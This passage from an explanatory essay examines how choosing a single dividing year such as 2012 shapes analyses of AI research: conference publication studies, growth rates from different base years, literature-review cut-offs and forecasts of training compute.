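*Y*<sub>it</sub> = θ<sub>it</sub>*D*<sub>it</sub> + β*X*<sub>it</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + η<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

*Y* is the number of papers from the group at conference *i* in year *t*. *D* is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect. *X* is the conference's total number of papers. *f* represents patterns over time that conferences share, and λ is how strongly each conference follows them. The remaining terms are a fixed level for each conference, a fixed level for each year, and random error.

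The table shows their main estimates and each group's average share of papers across all 57 conferences. The third column gives the number of papers the model predicts from the group for every 100 papers a conference adds.

| Group | Share of all papers | Expected per 100 added papers | Estimated effect, papers per conference per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 12.3% | 6.9 | +44.5 |
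| Universities ranked 1–50 | 35.3% | 28.2 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 10.6% | 12.6 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 11.7% | 15.5 | −5.6 |

Ahmed and Wahed conclude that companies and elite universities "crowded out" lower-ranked universities. Most of the companies' additional papers had university co-authors, mainly from the top 50 universities.

The second and third columns suggest a more cautious reading. If an AI conference grew by 1,000 papers and large technology companies kept a constant 12.3% share, they would gain 123 papers. The model predicts only 69 from the conference's growth, so the other 54 could appear as an effect of deep learning. Constant shares at a fast-growing conference would give all four estimates the signs they have, including the negative signs for the two lower-ranked groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because companies' share rose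 at all ten AI conferences. But "crowded out" means that lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than the model predicted, and their actual numbers may still have grown.

### What the 2012 date assumes

The model treats everything before 2012 as unaffected by deep learning. That is doubtful for companies, since their own results had already convinced speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM that it worked. Ahmed and Wahed argue that the change was unexpected, quoting a 2009 remark by Raina and colleagues that deep learning models were too slow for large-scale use. But in the same paper, Raina and colleagues offered a solution, which was to train the models much faster on graphics processors.

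Dividing the record at a single date also attributes to the contest everything that separated AI conferences from the others afterwards. The estimated effect was small from 2012 to 2014, became much larger from 2016 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. If every year counts equally, the eight-year average of 44.5 papers implies a total of 356, about half of them from 2019. By then Google had bought DeepMind, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and Google had introduced the transformer. Ahmed and Wahed plausibly connect the rise to the hardware stages that OpenAI described, but those stages began in 2014 and 2016.

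They also ran several checks, which support some parts of the finding more than others.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend the shock came in 2009 | no clear effect from 2009 to 2012 (p = 0.34), and similar results for dates two and four years early | no large change was already under way |
| Use software engineering conferences instead of AI | no clear effect after 2012 | the rise wasn't common to all of computer science |
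| Divide credit for each paper among its authors | effect for large technology companies falls from 44.5 to 22.1 | the direction is reliable, but the size isn't |
| Remove the ten largest technology companies | effect for all companies falls from 46.6 to 19.9 | a few companies account for more than half |
| Use a different university ranking | effect for the top 50 falls from 40.2 to 19.0 | the size depends on who counts as elite |

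Testing false dates is the most relevant check on 2012, but it might miss a slow divergence that began in 2009. Over three years, such a divergence could look as small as the effect did in the first three years after the real contest.

Moving the date later, to 2014, would be a harder test because the model would have to match 2012 and 2013 as ordinary years. If it matched them as well as it matched earlier years, nothing detectable had happened at these conferences in 2012. The researchers could also check whether companies' papers increased at the vision conferences before the language ones, as they should have if deep learning was the cause.

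The method also assumes that the change being studied didn't affect the comparison conferences. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that companies may have moved researchers from other subjects into AI, which would reduce their publishing at those conferences and exaggerate the estimated effect. They reply that companies were publishing less research overall, but that doesn't remove the concern, because a company could have cut its other research to pay for AI.

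A separate regression on computing power has a more serious problem with dates. The study estimates each year's compute by extrapolating OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend, which reaches 186,000 petaflop/s-days (1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) in 2019. That is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-3 the following year. The 2019 value makes up 85% of the sum for all 20 years, so the regression mostly compares 2019 with the other years. It can't separate the effect of compute from anything else that was unusual about AI conferences in 2019.

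The study is good evidence that large companies and elite universities gained ground at AI conferences after 2012. It is weaker evidence that the contest itself caused this, and most of the measured effect came at least four years later.

### Growth from a convenient base year

A dividing year can also be the starting point for a growth rate. NeurIPS submissions grew 16% a year from 2001 to 2025, 25% a year from 2013 to 2025, and 32% a year from 2023 to 2025. All three figures are correct, but quoting only one can make the conference's growth look moderate or explosive, depending on the starting year.

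The effect is strongest over short periods. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5× a year after that. Over the three years to the end of 2025, this is a 37.5-fold increase (6 × 2.5 × 2.5), an average of 3.3× a year. Starting one year later lowers the average to 2.5×. The higher rate includes the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT, so it would be a poor guide to later years.

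An error in the base year's value also matters more over short periods. If the value is too low by a factor of *k*, the annual growth factor over *n* years is too high by a factor of *k*<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Even the most reliable compute estimates in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* have a threefold margin of error. A base value too low by that factor would raise the annual growth factor by 44% over three years, but by only 10% over twelve.

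Fitting a line to many models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. The central estimate was close to the long-run rate, but the interval included both a sharp slowdown and a doubling of the pace.

### Literature reviews with a cut-off date

Suppose a reviewer wants to know when deep learning first succeeded but searches only for papers from 2012 onwards. The reviewer will conclude that it first succeeded in 2012, because the search excludes all earlier papers.

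Such a search could miss much of the early work. In the appendix where they argue for 2010, Sevilla and colleagues cite eleven works as evidence that deep learning or its main ingredients came before AlexNet. The search would find only two of them, because the other nine are from 2011 or earlier.

How much harm a cut-off year does depends on the study's question. Older papers may add little to a review of methods in use today, but they are needed to trace where those methods came from or to check whether a problem is new. In 2013, the average reference in machine learning, vision and language papers was more than ten years old, so a 2012 cut-off would exclude much of the work those papers built on.

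Reviewers can keep the cut-off and still find the most important older work by following the references of the papers they include. This takes extra time and favours famous papers, but it prevents the review's conclusions from being determined by the search dates. Reviewers should also check what the date in a database means, since a search by arXiv posting date would include the old conference papers added to arXiv in 2012.

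### Forecasts that depend on one period

Two analyses took the years behind OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time as typical and asked how long the trend could last.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) used the 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI first published. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who paid and whether specialised chips made computing much cheaper.

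The trend did end within that time, but long before it reached the spending limits. On Carey's figures, private companies could have kept it going until early 2022, when the largest run would have used about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest estimate in the Our World in Data dataset, was still slightly below that in September 2026. Grok 4, from 2025, cost an estimated $490 million, about 1/400 of Carey's limit for governments. Carey described these limits as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

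CSET applied the same reasoning in January 2022. Its researchers calculated that if the 3.4-month trend continued and computing prices stayed the same, training one model would cost more than the Apollo programme's peak annual budget (as a share of GDP) by October 2024 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025, training one model would take every AI chip in every data centre three years.

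CSET was right that this couldn't happen, and it noted that GPT-3 was already below the trend line, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days against a predicted 20,000. But it wrongly concluded that progress would probably depend much more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage". The largest known run grew about 3,000-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, which was slower than the earlier trend but still very fast.

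The table shows how much a projection depends on the choice of period. Each row starts from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in May 2020 and applies a growth rate published by early 2022. The second row uses the rate for the slow period in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, and the last three use rates from Sevilla and colleagues.

| Period taken as typical | Doubling time | Predicted largest run, September 2026 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
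|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 1.7 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1,800 times too high |
| 2018–2020 | at least 2 years | at most 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | at least 340 times too low |
| 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 250 times too low |
| 2015–2022, large-scale models only | 9.9 months | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 times too low |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 5.7 months | 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.4 times too high |

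The highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of about 600,000, although all of them start from the same model. The longest period since 2010 gave the best prediction, probably because it averaged over the rapid growth before 2018 and the pause after it. Large-scale models, the group that seemed most relevant, gave a much worse prediction.

A longer period also gave a better estimate of cost growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used data from 2009 to July 2022 and estimated growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1×. Epoch AI now puts the rate at 3.5×, which is closer to that estimate than to the 5× to 8× that Carey's figures imply. These two cases don't prove that longer periods are always better, because a long period would mislead forecasters after a real and lasting change.

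Forecasters face the same choice today. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the rapid growth since 2020 is likely to slow soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one. If that is right, the years since 2020 will prove as unusual as 2012 to 2018.

### Remedies and their costs

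Researchers can replace the dividing year with a range of years and leave that range out of the comparison. In the S-curve example, comparing 2006–2010 with 2018–2022 gives a difference of 97 points, almost the full change, compared with 47 when the data is divided at 2012. But leaving out the transition discards seven years of data, and the two groups are so far apart in time that many other things could have changed between them.

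Separate dates for each subfield fit the history better than a single date, and they let researchers test whether companies' papers increased at vision conferences first. They also leave fewer papers in each comparison and give researchers more chances to find an effect by luck. Researchers can limit that risk by choosing the dates from other evidence, such as contest entries, rather than from the outcome they are studying.

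Periods can also overlap, as Sevilla and colleagues' Deep Learning and Large-Scale Eras do. Researchers then need a rule for assigning each model to a trend, and that rule can be hard to defend. They also can't simply add the totals for overlapping periods.

Using several indicators protects against a fault in any one of them. A jump in arXiv papers in 2012 looks less impressive next to flat NeurIPS submissions. But indicators may differ for good reasons, and the researcher then has to explain which one suits the question instead of reporting a single date.

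The easiest remedy is to repeat the analysis for neighbouring years, but the result to expect depends on the claim. If the claim is about growth since roughly 2012, the result should stay the same when the year moves, whereas if the claim is that an event in 2012 caused a change, the effect should weaken or disappear when the date is wrong. The steady-growth example gives a ratio of 3.05 and a p-value of 0.001 for every dividing year, so these figures are not evidence that a change happened in any particular year.

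### When a single year does no harm

A single-year boundary is easy to state and reproduce. Two researchers who divide the same papers at 1 January 2012 will get the same two groups. If they divide them at "the early 2010s", their groups may differ, and readers won't know whether their results differ because of the data or the boundary.

Using the same dividing year in every study, such as 2012, also makes it harder for researchers to try different years until a result looks significant, though the fixed year may be slightly wrong. Ahmed and Wahed's design is strong in this respect because they took their date from a documented event rather than from a search through their own results.

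The exact year often makes almost no difference. Sevilla and colleagues reported the doubling time with the deep learning era starting in 2010 and in 2012, and the two results were nearly the same.

Fast growth makes the boundary even less important for totals. In the invented field that grows 25% a year, the papers from 2010 and 2011 make up only 1.6% of everything published from 2010 to 2025. A count of the field's papers since deep learning took off is therefore nearly the same whether it starts in 2010 or 2012.
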